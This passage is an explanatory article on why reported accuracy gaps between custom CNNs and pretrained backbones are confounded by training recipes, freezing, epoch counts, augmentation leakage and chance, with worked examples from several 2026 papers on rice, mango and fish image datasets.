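# Custom networks against fine-tuned pretrained models: what reported accuracy gaps measure

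## What does a table of a custom network against pretrained models compare?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as healthy and diseased leaves or different species of fish. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Researchers who need one for a new task can design a network and train it on their own pictures, or they can download a standard network already trained on a large public collection and adapt it. Many papers in applied fields such as agriculture, aquaculture and medical imaging report the accuracy of both kinds of network in a table.

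Elayaraja, Nandipati and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of lightweight and pre-trained deep learning models for multi-class classification*, give a typical case. They photographed diseased fish on farms in Thailand and kept 56 photographs of each of four species, 45 for training and 11 for testing. They then compared how well four networks identified the species in the 44 test photographs. The network they designed themselves, with three convolutional layers, got 17 right (38.6%). Of the three standard networks, VGG16 got 19 (43.2%), InceptionV3 got 25 (56.8%) and ResNet-50 got 11 (25%). The researchers concluded that pretrained networks, especially InceptionV3, do better on small datasets.

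Other papers with the same design reach the opposite result. Andrianos, Kostopoulos and colleagues (2025) graded brain tumours from 1,284 scan slices in *Development of a Fully Optimized Convolutional Neural Network for Astrocytoma Classification*. Their own network averaged 98.05%, higher than four pretrained networks.

Researchers often say that they trained all the models under the same conditions. Khan, Muniat and Zannat (2026), in *Performance Analysis of Image Classification on Bangladeshi Datasets*, describe "identical experimental settings", and *Brain Tumor Classification in MRI Images Using Combined Transfer Learning* lists one learning rate, one batch size and one number of epochs for a custom network and six pretrained ones. These shared settings hold less constant across the models than they seem to.

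### What goes into one row

Most of these tables compare convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records where each filter's pattern occurs. Later layers combine those patterns into larger ones, and a final classifier turns the result into one score per category. The *architecture* specifies how many layers and filters the network has and how they connect. The *weights* are the numbers, often millions of them, in the filters and the classifier.

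Training sets the network's weights. It starts from some initial values, runs labelled pictures through the network in small batches, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. One pass through the training pictures is an *epoch*.

The starting values can be random, which is *training from scratch*. Or they can come from earlier training on a different and much larger dataset, which is *pretraining*. The usual source is ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, from pencils to animals. A *custom network*, one whose layers the researchers designed themselves, nearly always starts from random weights, because nobody has pretrained it. A standard architecture such as ResNet-50 can enter the table in three different ways:

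- Training from scratch keeps the architecture and discards the ImageNet weights.
- *Frozen features* keeps the ImageNet weights fixed and trains only a new final classifier. For a two-category task with ResNet-50, that leaves 4,098 trainable numbers (the count in one of the rows that Khan and colleagues print) out of more than 23 million.
- *Full fine-tuning* starts from the ImageNet weights and goes on training all of them.

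Some researchers unfreeze only the upper layers, which falls between freezing the pretrained network and fine-tuning all of it. A row labelled "ResNet-50" could therefore refer to any of several training procedures, and the choice matters. *A Comparative Study of Custom CNNs, Pre-trained Models, and Transfer Learning* (2026) found that frozen VGG-16 features consistently did worse than fine-tuning.

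Someone also has to choose the *hyperparameters*, the settings that training itself does not learn. Andrianos and colleagues sort them into three kinds. Training hyperparameters include the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size. Regularization hyperparameters, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, keep the network from memorising its training pictures. Architectural hyperparameters, such as the number and size of the filters, are also part of the network's design. The designer of a custom network can adjust its layers to suit the dataset, as Andrianos and colleagues did with an automated search, while a downloaded backbone comes with its layers already set. The *training recipe* is everything else: the hyperparameters, the schedule, and the random flips and rotations (data augmentation) that vary the training pictures.

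Careful researchers divide their images into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and hold back the test set until the end to measure the result they report. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) split their microscope images 70/15/15 and selected the version of each network with the lowest validation loss before scoring it on the test images. They also kept all cells from one source image in the same set, because neighbouring cells share lighting and focus, and splitting them between sets would make the test too easy.

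Many smaller studies split their data into only two sets, with no separate validation set. The fish photographs were divided into training and testing sets, and Andrianos and colleagues used one held-out quarter of their slices for both "testing/validation". When researchers use the same pictures to choose a model's settings and to score it, the score tends to be too high, and more so for whichever model had more settings tried.

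### Four differences between two rows

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) describes accuracy as a function of architecture, training setting and measurement noise. When a table compares a custom network with a pretrained backbone, it helps to separate the starting weights from the rest of the training setting, since papers making this comparison are usually about those weights. The two rows then differ in architecture, starting weights, other training settings and measurement noise.

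The gap can be written as a sum. Let B(*a*, *w*) be the accuracy that architecture *a*, started from weights *w*, would reach on average under its best recipe. Let L be the points that a row loses because its actual recipe was not the best one for it, and let E be the luck, good or bad, in its reported score. Each row's accuracy is then B − L + E, and the pretrained row minus the custom row equals the sum of these terms:

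- architecture: B(standard, random) − B(custom, random)
- starting weights: B(standard, pretrained) − B(standard, random)
- recipe fit: L(custom row) − L(pretrained row)
- chance: E(pretrained row) − E(custom row)

How well the training settings suit each network can outweigh every other difference between them. A results table in *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* has five rows for VGG16, each with different settings. Four of them have exactly the same accuracy, 27.371%, with precision and recall of zero. A network that gives every picture the same answer would produce that pattern. The best custom row reached 72.9%, and most of the 45-point gap probably measures VGG16's failure to train. ResNet-50's score on the fish looks similar, since naming one species every time would give exactly 25% accuracy on a test set with 11 photographs of each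 of four species.

Chance affects measured accuracy through both the test set and the training run. The fish paper's test set has 44 photographs, and the number classified correctly differs by two between the custom network and VGG16. Training produces a slightly different network each time because the starting values and the order of the pictures are random. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) reports 50 runs for each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The standard deviation of test accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points, and both extremes came from the same architecture on different datasets.

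The sum is exact whatever the value of B(standard, random), because that term is added once and subtracted once. InceptionV3's 18-point lead on the fish is therefore consistent with its architecture, trained from scratch, being far better than the custom one, equal to it, or worse.

### The missing cells

Two factors, architecture (custom or standard) and starting weights (random or pretrained), give a two-by-two table. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few papers to fill all four cells. It compares ResNet-50 with a family of small custom convolutional networks at detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, starting each network from both random and ImageNet-pretrained weights. The scores below are for training on 5,000 images. Each score is an AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, so guessing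 would score 50%.

| | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Custom architecture (CBR-LargeT) | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Standard architecture (ResNet-50) | 92.2% | 94.6% |

Most papers that compare custom and pretrained networks report only the top left and bottom right cells. Here those two cells would show the pretrained backbone one point ahead, which a reader might credit to either its design or its ImageNet training. The other two cells let us split that gain in two ways. Changing the architecture first, with random weights, lowers the score by 1.4 points, and adding pretraining then raises it by 2.4. Pretraining the custom network first raises the score by 0.3 points, and changing the architecture then adds 0.7. The effect of architecture therefore has no single value in this table, because it depends on the starting weights. The four terms in the sum above follow one of several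 possible orders of changes.

Raghu and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because pretraining mainly helps large networks, which were designed for a million training images. They reported no spread for the 5,000-image runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. With their full training set of around 200,000 images, the difference in how much pretraining helps nearly disappears. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.4% to 96.7% and left the custom network's at 96.2%.

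In a newer example, Graemer and Di Caprio trained two standard architectures on cell images, each from random weights and from pretrained weights. EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, reached 88.0% accuracy from random weights and 91.4% from pretrained weights. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others, reached 87.8% and 90.5%. The two architectures are therefore less than a point apart when they start from the same kind of weights. Giving pretrained weights only to the convolutional network would have put it 3.6 points ahead, while giving them only to the transformer would have put the transformer 2.5 points ahead. Graemer and Di Caprio attribute most of the advantage that earlier researchers had reported for convolutional networks on this dataset to such a difference in starting weights.

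Testing the custom architecture with pretrained weights takes a lot of compute, because someone must first train the custom network on ImageNet. Testing the standard architecture with random weights takes one more training run per backbone. *Experimental Comparison of Light-Weight and Deep CNN Models Across Diverse Datasets* (2026) includes this second test. Comparing the randomly initialized standard network with the custom network gives an estimate of the effect of architecture, and comparing it with the pretrained standard network gives an estimate of the effect of pretraining. The paper's results can't show whether using a pretrained custom network for these comparisons would give the same estimates.

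Even in a full table, each accuracy also depends on chance and on how well the training recipe suits the network. A network that starts from random weights needs longer training than a pretrained one, so giving both the same number of epochs favours the pretrained network. Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, trained EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. With at most 20 epochs each, the pretrained network led by 14.9 points. A separate scratch run on a 100-epoch schedule reduced the lead to 10.1 points. On those figures, from one run each, about a third of the original lead came from stopping the scratch network too early. To avoid this problem, Graemer and Di Caprio allowed their scratch networks up to 200 epochs and their pretrained ones up to 50.

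### Which question the table answers

Whether all this makes a comparison unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader could use a table like this to answer at least three questions.

*Which architecture is best when each is well tuned?* This is the question behind most claims for a new design. Wightman and colleagues say the ideal comparison would use the best possible recipe for each architecture, but concede that this is impractical. They developed one training recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, and trained both networks with each recipe on ImageNet. With the ResNet-50 recipe, ResNet-50 reached 79.9% accuracy and DeiT-S 79.6%. With the DeiT-S recipe, DeiT-S reached 80.4% and ResNet-50 79.2%. When each network uses its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a percentage point. A shared recipe therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison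 for this question, and the starting weights also have to match.

A table can show which procedure works best under a stated budget. In that comparison, the pretrained weights are a legitimate part of the procedure. A clinic with 500 scans and one graphics card can download them for free and doesn't need to know how ResNet-50 would do without them. Shahriar accordingly compares "model packages", each an architecture together with its public weights, and says that this does not isolate architecture. The table also needs to state how the budget is measured. Shahriar's 100-epoch run took 154 minutes and the shorter one took 32, but neither figure includes pretraining on ImageNet. The number of settings tried is also part of the budget, so if the custom network had a long automated search, each backbone should get a search of the same size.

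Someone who will run each network once, with default settings, wants to know which will work best. Training every network with the same recipe answers that reasonably well, provided the researchers did not first tune the recipe for one of the networks.

The same two networks can rank differently under different training recipes. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, compared DenseNet121, pretrained on ImageNet, with EVA-X-S, pretrained on chest X-rays, at finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Under a shared recipe fixed in advance, DenseNet121 had the higher AUC, 0.808 against 0.798. When they fine-tuned EVA-X-S with settings based on its developers' own, its AUC rose to 0.828, while DenseNet121 slipped to 0.805 under nearly the same settings. These results favor DenseNet121 for a reader who plans to use the shared recipe, and EVA-X-S for one willing to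 follow its developers' instructions. Seelaboyina and Khan point out that neither result isolates the effect of architecture or pretraining, because the two networks differ in both.

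## What happened when seven papers made the same comparison on the same datasets?

In January 2026, researchers at the University of Dhaka released at least seven papers that each compare a custom network with standard ones on the same five sets of photographs. The previous section drew on three of them, by Khan and colleagues, Papon and Rabby (*Experimental Comparison of Light-Weight and Deep CNN Models Across Diverse Datasets*), and Akhand (*A Comparative Study of Custom CNNs, Pre-trained Models, and Transfer Learning*). Of the other four groups, Tanvir, Ruslan and Solaiman (2026) trained every network for 10 epochs in *Comparative Analysis of Custom CNN Architectures versus Pre-trained Models and Transfer Learning*. Tabassum, Tuba and Naznin (2026) used 5 epochs in *Training a Custom CNN on Five Heterogeneous Image Datasets*, and Avro, Lina and Sharmin (2026) used 20 in *Evaluation of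 Convolutional Neural Network For Image Classification*. Suny, Islam and Hossain (2026) used 5 to 50, depending on the dataset, in *Reliable Deep Learning for Small-Scale Classifications*.

The photographs show auto-rickshaws in traffic, blocked footpaths, damaged roads, 15 varieties of mango and 35 varieties of rice. Several of the groups also used the same standard networks, so a reader can see how much one architecture's score varies between papers.

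The result varies most on the rice dataset. *PaddyVarietyBD* (Tahsin, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes 14,000 microscope pictures of 35 rice varieties, with 100 kernels of each variety photographed in four orientations. Rotating, shearing and flipping the pictures produced four altered copies of each, adding another 56,000. The varieties look much alike, and random guessing would get 2.9% right.

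The next table gives each group's protocol for the rice dataset. Adam and SGD are two common optimizers, which are rules for adjusting a network's weights based on its error.

| Paper | Epochs | Optimizer and learning rate | Pretrained weights | Pictures scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suny and colleagues | Not stated for rice | Not stated | "Fine-tuned", extent not stated | Share not stated for rice |
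| Tabassum and colleagues | 5 (10 in one table) | Adam, 0.001 | Frozen | 20%, validation |
| Tanvir and colleagues | 10 | Adam, 0.001 (given for the custom network) | Frozen and fully fine-tuned, in separate rows | Test set, size not stated |
| Papon and Rabby | Until validation loss stalls for 10 epochs | Adam, 0.001, halved when progress stalls | Not stated | 15%, test |
| Avro and colleagues | 20 | Adam, 0.0001 from scratch, 0.001 if frozen | Frozen | 20%, validation |
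| Khan and colleagues | Up to 30 (custom network) | Adam, 0.00001 (custom network), adjusted by dataset | Frozen for rice | Not stated |
| Akhand | 20 | SGD, 0.01, falling over time | Frozen, and last block fine-tuned, in separate rows | 10%, test |

And these are the accuracies they reported on the rice, in percent, in order of the custom network's score:

| Paper | Custom network | Standard, from scratch | Standard, pretrained and frozen | Standard, pretrained and fine-tuned |
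|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suny and colleagues, original pictures | 34.8 | | | |
| Tabassum and colleagues | 36 | ResNet-18 38, VGG-16 29 | ResNet-18 76, VGG-16 70 | |
| Tanvir and colleagues | 52.9 | | ResNet-18 67.7, VGG-16 60.2 | ResNet-18 93.1, VGG-16 92.3 |
| Suny and colleagues, altered copies | 56.9 | | | ResNet-50 86.9, VGG-16 86.0 |
| Papon and Rabby | 78.8 | ResNet-18 91.7, EfficientNet-B0 86.6 | ResNet-18 63.7, EfficientNet-B0 66.4 (freezing not stated) | |
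| Avro and colleagues | 81.5 to 86.8 | ResNet-50 92.2, VGG-16 89.4 | ResNet-50 69.7, VGG-16 67.7 | |
| Khan and colleagues | 89.7 | | ResNet-50 72.6, ConvNeXt-Tiny 92.0 | |
| Akhand | 91.8 | | VGG-16 93.1 | VGG-16 95.0 (last block only) |

The custom networks' accuracies range from 34.8% to 91.8%. Each group designed its own network, so some of that spread comes from differences in architecture, but size explains little of it. Suny and colleagues attribute their network's 30-point deficit against ResNet-50 to a "capacity bottleneck", but they give its size as 5.41 million weights, and the network that Avro and colleagues built reached 86.8% with 0.65 million. Suny's network has only two convolutional layers, with 6 and 16 filters, and nearly all its weights are in the first layer of the classifier, so it may have too few filters to tell rice varieties apart. It may also have needed more training,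 which is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report an optimizer, a learning rate or a number of epochs.

### The same architecture in different papers

The rows for standard networks give a cleaner comparison, because ResNet-18 and VGG-16 have the same layers whoever trains them (apart from the last one, which has to match the number of categories). Three of the papers include one or both of these networks trained from scratch. Their accuracies on all five datasets, in percent, are:

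| Dataset | ResNet-18, Tabassum and colleagues | ResNet-18, Papon and Rabby | VGG-16, Tabassum and colleagues | VGG-16, Avro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 38 | 91.7 | 29 | 89.4 |
| Mango | 61 | 96.6 | 55 | 97.6 |
| Footpaths | 64.0 | 80.6 | 58.1 | 77.8 |
| Road damage | 83.8 | 94.1 | 72.1 | 94.4 |
| Auto-rickshaws | 69 | 80.5 | 64 | 76.0 |

Architecture and starting weights are the same within each pair of columns, so these differences must come from the training recipe, how the images were chosen and split, and chance. Together, these factors shift ResNet-18's accuracy by 10 to 54 points and VGG-16's by 12 to 60.

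Some of the low scores come from networks that learned nothing. On the footpaths, Tabassum and colleagues report 58.06% accuracy and 33.71% precision for VGG-16 trained from scratch. Precision is the share of pictures given a label that belong to it. If a network puts every picture in the more common category, and that category holds a fraction *p* of the pictures, its accuracy is *p*. Its precision is *p* for that category and zero for the other, so the average weighted by category size is *p* × *p*. Since 0.5806 squared is 0.3371, VGG-16 almost certainly put every picture in one category. Its road-damage figures, 72.06% accuracy and 51.92% precision, fit the same pattern.

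Tabassum and colleagues attribute these failures to too little data for such a deep network. That can't be the whole explanation, because Avro and colleagues trained VGG-16 from scratch on the same two datasets and reached 77.8% and 94.4%. They used a tenth of the learning rate and four times as many epochs.

Papon and Rabby had a similar failure with EfficientNet-B0 on the road pictures. It scored 72.1%, and its average recall was exactly 50%, which is what a network would get if it put every picture in the same category. They suggest the network had too many parameters for the dataset. But ResNet-18, which has nearly three times as many, reached 94.1% in the same table when trained from scratch.

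These weak baselines also change how the custom network compares with ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Tabassum and colleagues report that the custom network beats ResNet-18 on four of the five datasets, and they conclude that deep networks trained from scratch are less practical for small datasets. In Papon and Rabby's tables, ResNet-18 trained from scratch beats the custom network on three datasets, ties on one and loses on one.

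### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones under one name

All seven groups use the term "transfer learning", but not always for the same procedure. Tabassum and colleagues and Avro and colleagues use it to mean frozen features, Tanvir and colleagues to mean fine-tuning every layer, and Akhand to mean fine-tuning only the last convolutional block and the classifier. Papon and Rabby don't say whether they froze the backbone. They probably did, because their pretrained ResNet-18 scored 63.7% on the rice dataset, close to the 67.7% that Tanvir and colleagues got with frozen features and far from the 93.1% they got with fine-tuning.

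Tanvir and colleagues tested pretrained networks with the backbone frozen and unfrozen under one protocol. Unfreezing it raised accuracy on the rice dataset by 25 points for ResNet-18 and 32 for VGG-16. The effect was smaller on easier datasets. ResNet-18 gained 7 points on the mango dataset and 1.5 on the road damage dataset, where frozen features already scored 98.5%.

When a paper doesn't say which procedure it used, you can sometimes tell from the number of trainable weights. ResNet-50 reduces each picture to 2,048 numbers, so a new final classifier for 35 varieties has 2,048 × 35 weights plus 35 offsets, or 71,715 in total. Khan and colleagues report exactly that number for ResNet-50 on the rice dataset, so they trained only the classifier. On the footpath dataset they report 16 million, so there they also trained much of the backbone, although both rows have the same label in the same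 table.

Scores for frozen backbones vary much less between papers than scores for networks trained from scratch. Frozen ResNet-50 got 69.7% on the rice dataset in one paper and 72.6% in another. ResNet-18 got between 64% and 76% in three papers, if Papon and Rabby did freeze theirs. This smaller variation is to be expected, because when only a single linear layer is trained on top of a fixed backbone, the usual training error is a convex function of the weights. That isn't guaranteed when every layer is trainable. With a convex error, training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so different optimizers and learning rates should reach roughly the same result, given enough steps.

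The choice of frozen backbone still matters a great deal. Khan and colleagues got 92.0% on the rice with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, which was 19 points more than they got with a frozen ResNet-50. The ConvNeXt-Tiny model had 28,451 trainable weights, far too few to include any of its convolutional layers, so its backbone was frozen too.

### How the verdict flips

Whether a pretrained backbone appears to help on the rice dataset depends on which paper one reads. In Tanvir and colleagues' paper, fine-tuned ResNet-18 beat the custom network by 40 points, 93.1% to 52.9%. By contrast, Avro and colleagues' best custom network beat frozen ResNet-50 by 17 points, Papon and Rabby's beat pretrained ResNet-18 by 15, and Khan and colleagues' beat ResNet-50 by 17.

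Freezing explains only part of the disagreement. Tabassum and colleagues also report a 40-point lead for pretrained ResNet-18, but theirs was frozen. It scored 76%, well below the fine-tuned one, while their custom network scored only 36%. A gap of the same size can come from a strong backbone or from a weak custom network.

The papers still disagree when each pretrained network is compared with the same architecture trained from scratch instead of with a custom network. On the rice dataset, starting ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights raised accuracy by 38 points in Tabassum and colleagues' experiments and lowered it by 28 in Papon and Rabby's. For VGG-16, it raised accuracy by 41 points in Tabassum and colleagues' experiments and lowered it by 22 in Avro and colleagues'.

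Each group offers an explanation that fits its own results. Avro and colleagues argue that networks learn about everyday objects from ImageNet, while rice varieties differ in fine texture. They add that freezing the layers kept the network from adapting. Papon and Rabby also blame features that transfer poorly. Tanvir and colleagues argue that networks gain from ImageNet the "sophisticated feature representations" that the task requires.

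The other papers' results help to distinguish between these possible causes. Fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached 93.1% in 10 epochs, so ImageNet weights are a good starting point for rice when they are fine-tuned. Frozen ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 92.0%, so at least one set of ImageNet features separates the varieties without fine-tuning. The most likely cause of the poor results is therefore freezing an older backbone, the second half of Avro and colleagues' explanation.

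Tanvir and colleagues' claim is harder to check because they didn't train ResNet-18 from scratch. Papon and Rabby did, and got 91.7% accuracy. If ResNet-18 would do as well from scratch under Tanvir and colleagues' protocol, pretraining explains only 1.4 points of their 40-point gap, and the rest comes from ResNet-18's architecture or from a custom network that was still far from its best accuracy. But their 10 epochs may be too few to train ResNet-18 from scratch, in which case pretraining explains more, and we can't tell from the published results whether that's so.

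### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the papers also report their own results inconsistently. Tabassum and colleagues write that VGG-16 with frozen ImageNet weights reached 97.1% on the road damage dataset, but they list 88.2% in their table. The custom network scored 89.7%, so VGG-16 is either the best of the five models or worse than the custom one, depending on which figure is right.

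Khan and colleagues report in their abstract that pretrained networks consistently outperformed the custom one, but in their table the custom network beats ResNet-50 on three of five datasets. Their text also gives 85.03% after 20 epochs as the result for four datasets, a figure that isn't in the table. Suny and colleagues write that their network matched, and occasionally surpassed, networks like ResNet-50 on the three datasets with few categories, but in their tables it trails ResNet-50 by 3 to 9 points on all three.

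Akhand's numbers need the most caution. The road test set has 45 pictures, so getting 42, 43 or 44 right gives an accuracy of 93.3%, 95.6% or 97.8%. Akhand reports 94.2%, 95.0% and 96.8%, none of which is possible from a single run. An average over several runs could produce them, but the paper mentions no repeated runs. The training times are also odd, with the custom network taking 11.8 seconds per epoch on 9,800 rice pictures and 12.6 seconds on 315 road pictures. Several captions still contain drafting notes, such as "fill with exact counts from your code".

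This matters for the rice dataset because Akhand's results on it are outliers. Frozen VGG-16 scored between 60% and 70% in three other papers and 93.1% in Akhand's. A larger trainable classifier might explain some of the difference. But until someone reproduces the result, the custom network's 91.8% is weak evidence that a custom network can match a pretrained backbone on this task. Khan and colleagues' 89.7% is somewhat better evidence, though they don't say how they split the images.

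### Copies of the same kernel on both sides of the split

Test pictures should be new to the network, but many of the rice test pictures were not. Tabassum and colleagues merged the original pictures with their rotated, sheared or flipped copies, shuffled them, and then set aside 20% for validation. Each original had four copies, so every picture in the merged set had four other versions. If a picture was held out, the chance that all four other versions were too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every picture used for scoring therefore had another version of itself in the training set.

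Leaving out the altered copies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Tahsin and colleagues photographed each kernel four times, so if a random split puts 80% of the original pictures in the training set, about 99% of the held-out pictures will have at least one other view of their kernel in the training set. With 70% in training, as in Papon and Rabby's paper, the figure is about 97%. Keeping all four views of a kernel in the same set would fix this, but none of the seven papers describes doing so.

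This probably makes the scores too high as estimates of accuracy on new kernels. Ameen, Badary and colleagues (2023), in *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?*, tested this kind of leak directly on 11,759 photographs of bladder tissue. They made eight versions of each photograph by flipping and rotating it, fine-tuned four pretrained networks to tell cancer from inflammation, and varied only which pictures they augmented and when. Augmenting before separating the test set made the test results too optimistic. Augmenting after that, but before dividing the remaining pictures into training and validation sets, made the validation accuracy too high. The second finding is relevant to Tabassum and colleagues, who scored their networks on validation pictures.

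*RIDGE*, a checklist for medical image segmentation, therefore includes a rule that augmentation should come only after the split. In *Vision normalizing flows for the probability-informed detection of banana diseases*, for example, the researchers split the original photographs first and kept every altered version in the same set as its original.

The size of the leak's effect on each rice score is unknown. The leak pushes scores up, so it can't explain why Tabassum and colleagues' scores are so low. It might widen the gap between networks trained from scratch and frozen ones, because a network that can adjust all its layers has more capacity to memorise individual kernels than one that trains only a single linear layer.

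It also makes a result from Suny and colleagues harder to interpret. Their custom network rose from 34.8% to 56.9% when they trained it on the 56,000 altered copies instead of the 14,000 originals, and they credit the greater diversity of the data. But the larger set also gave the network four times as many training steps per epoch. They don't say whether they split the pictures before or after augmentation, and if they did it after, part of the gain could be leakage.

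### Why the settings cannot be separated

The low scores in Tabassum and colleagues' paper don't seem to come from training for only 5 epochs. Their merged rice set was much larger than the others, so each epoch included more pictures. Five passes through 56,000 training pictures come to 280,000 pictures shown, while Akhand's 20 passes through 9,800 come to 196,000. By this count Tabassum and colleagues trained their networks for longer, yet their custom network scored 56 points lower than Akhand's.

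Several other differences could have contributed. Tabassum and colleagues altered the rice pictures more heavily during training than the other groups did, and they kept the learning rate constant, while Akhand and Papon and Rabby lowered it. The choice of epoch to report also makes a difference. The validation accuracy of Tabassum and colleagues' custom network on the rice pictures peaked at 46.4% and had fallen to 38.3% by the last epoch. They give both figures in the text, but their results table has 36%. Avro and colleagues saved each network at its best validation accuracy and then scored it on the same validation pictures, which favours the network whose accuracy fluctuates most.

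Only Avro and colleagues varied individual settings and reported the results, and they did so only for their custom network, trying three combinations of learning rate and dropout. They describe one setting for each baseline. On the rice dataset, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 improved the custom network's accuracy from 81.5% to 86.8%, while removing dropout from the classifier changed it by 0.1 points. They trained the standard networks from scratch only at the lower learning rate, so it is unknown whether the higher one would have helped them too. This could decide the ranking on the footpath dataset, where the custom network scored 78.6%, 81.9% and 82.7% under its three settings and ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 80.2%.

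## Does giving every model the same training settings make the comparison fair?

ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the rice pictures scored 38% in one paper and 91.7% in another, partly because the two groups chose different settings. Training every model in a table with the same settings removes that source of difference within the table. But the same settings can suit one network and put another at a disadvantage, and networks that start from random weights need several different settings from pretrained ones.

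### How one recipe suits some networks better

The two kinds of network differ most clearly in how long they need to train. A pretrained network already has filters for edges and textures, while a network with random weights must learn them from the new pictures. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), a comparison of ImageNet networks on other image datasets, found that training from scratch always benefited from more training time, while fine-tuning did not always benefit.

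An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two networks sort pictures into ten categories, and both start at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. The pretrained one learns quickly and levels off at 90%. Its accuracy after t epochs is 90 − 80e^(−t/2). The custom one learns a tenth as fast but levels off at 93%, and its accuracy is 93 − 83e^(−t/20).

| Epochs | Pretrained | Custom | Leader |
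|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.5% | 42.7% | Pretrained, by 46.8 points |
| 30 | 90.0% | 74.5% | Pretrained, by 15.5 points |
| 60 | 90.0% | 88.9% | Pretrained, by 1.1 points |
| 100 | 90.0% | 92.4% | Custom, by 2.4 points |

The curves cross between epochs 66 and 67. A comparison that stopped at epoch 10 would show a very large advantage for the pretrained network, while one that stopped at epoch 100 would show a small advantage for the custom network. In each comparison, both networks would have trained for the same number of epochs.

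Real curves can meet in a similar way. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) compares two training runs of a network on JFT-300M, a very large photograph collection. One run started from random weights and the other from ImageNet weights, with the same schedule. The ImageNet run was ahead for the first 15 million training steps, and then the two were level.

The learning rate is harder to share between models. For a single weight x with error ½λx², the best value is 0, and λ measures how sharply the error curves. Each training step replaces x with (1 − ηλ)x, where η is the learning rate. If η is above 2/λ, every step overshoots 0 and leaves x farther from it. If η is 0.01/λ, each step closes 1% of the remaining distance, so 37% of the original distance is left after 100 steps. That may be good enough for a pretrained weight that started near 0, but not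 for a random one that started far away.

A higher learning rate helps the random weight but can harm the pretrained one. Each batch of pictures gives a rough estimate of which way to move, so the weight keeps jittering around its best value, and the jitter grows with the learning rate. If a pretrained weight starts closer to its best value than the jitter would keep it, training moves it away. Real networks have millions of weights and a more complicated error, but the pattern seems to hold. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, training from scratch generally worked best with higher learning rates and more weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, so the researchers searched a different range of settings for it.

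A small batch size can favour the pretrained network when the models use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the current batch. A few pictures give poor estimates of both. A pretrained network can instead use the values stored during its ImageNet training, which a network starting from random weights doesn't have.

Using the same picture size for both networks can favour the custom one. ResNet-50 shrinks a picture by a factor of 32 along each side before its final classifier, so a 224-pixel picture becomes a 7 × 7 grid and a 64-pixel picture becomes a 2 × 2 grid. At 64 pixels, a shallow custom network might work well while the pretrained network loses most of the detail it needs. Using the same regularization can favour either network, since the amount that keeps a large network from memorising a small dataset may prevent a small network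 from learning it at all.

### When training from scratch catches up

Object detectors draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. In 2018, most researchers trained them by starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether that was necessary in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They trained the same detectors from random and from pretrained weights on COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs. In both cases, they replaced batch normalization with a method that works for small batches, and they varied the number of training steps. For the other hyperparameters, they used values that earlier researchers had optimized for fine-tuning.

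The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding objects and placing the boxes accurately.

| Training steps | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, random | ResNet-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
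| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

The shortest of these schedules was a typical length for fine-tuning. A researcher who used it for both versions of ResNet-50 would have concluded that pretraining added 3.5 points, but that advantage disappeared with three times as many steps.

Longer training no longer closed the gap when there was little data. With 10,000 COCO photographs, the detector trained from scratch scored 25.9 against the pretrained detector's 26.0, though it took 220,000 steps instead of 60,000. With 3,500 photographs it scored only 9.3 against 16.0, and with 1,000 it scored 3.5 against 9.9. On those 1,000, its training error fell as low as the pretrained detector's, so it had trained for long enough and was memorising the photographs. He and colleagues had chosen the settings for the pretrained detector, so they also searched for better ones for the scratch detector, which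 raised its score from 3.5 to 5.4.

Factors other than the number of photographs also matter. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset with 15,000 training photographs, the detector trained from scratch scored 77.6, against 82.7 for the pretrained one, despite training for eight times as many steps. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that it fell short because VOC has only 2.3 objects per photograph and 20 categories, compared with about 7 objects and 80 categories in COCO.

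Many papers on custom networks use a few hundred or a few thousand photographs, each with a single label. That is closer to the conditions in which scratch training failed to catch up, so more epochs would probably narrow the gap in those papers without closing it. Scratch networks also stayed behind on longer schedules in newer image classification experiments by Shahriar and by Graemer and Di Caprio. But all these experiments used standard architectures, and a small custom network might need less data.

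### The best settings also depend on the pictures

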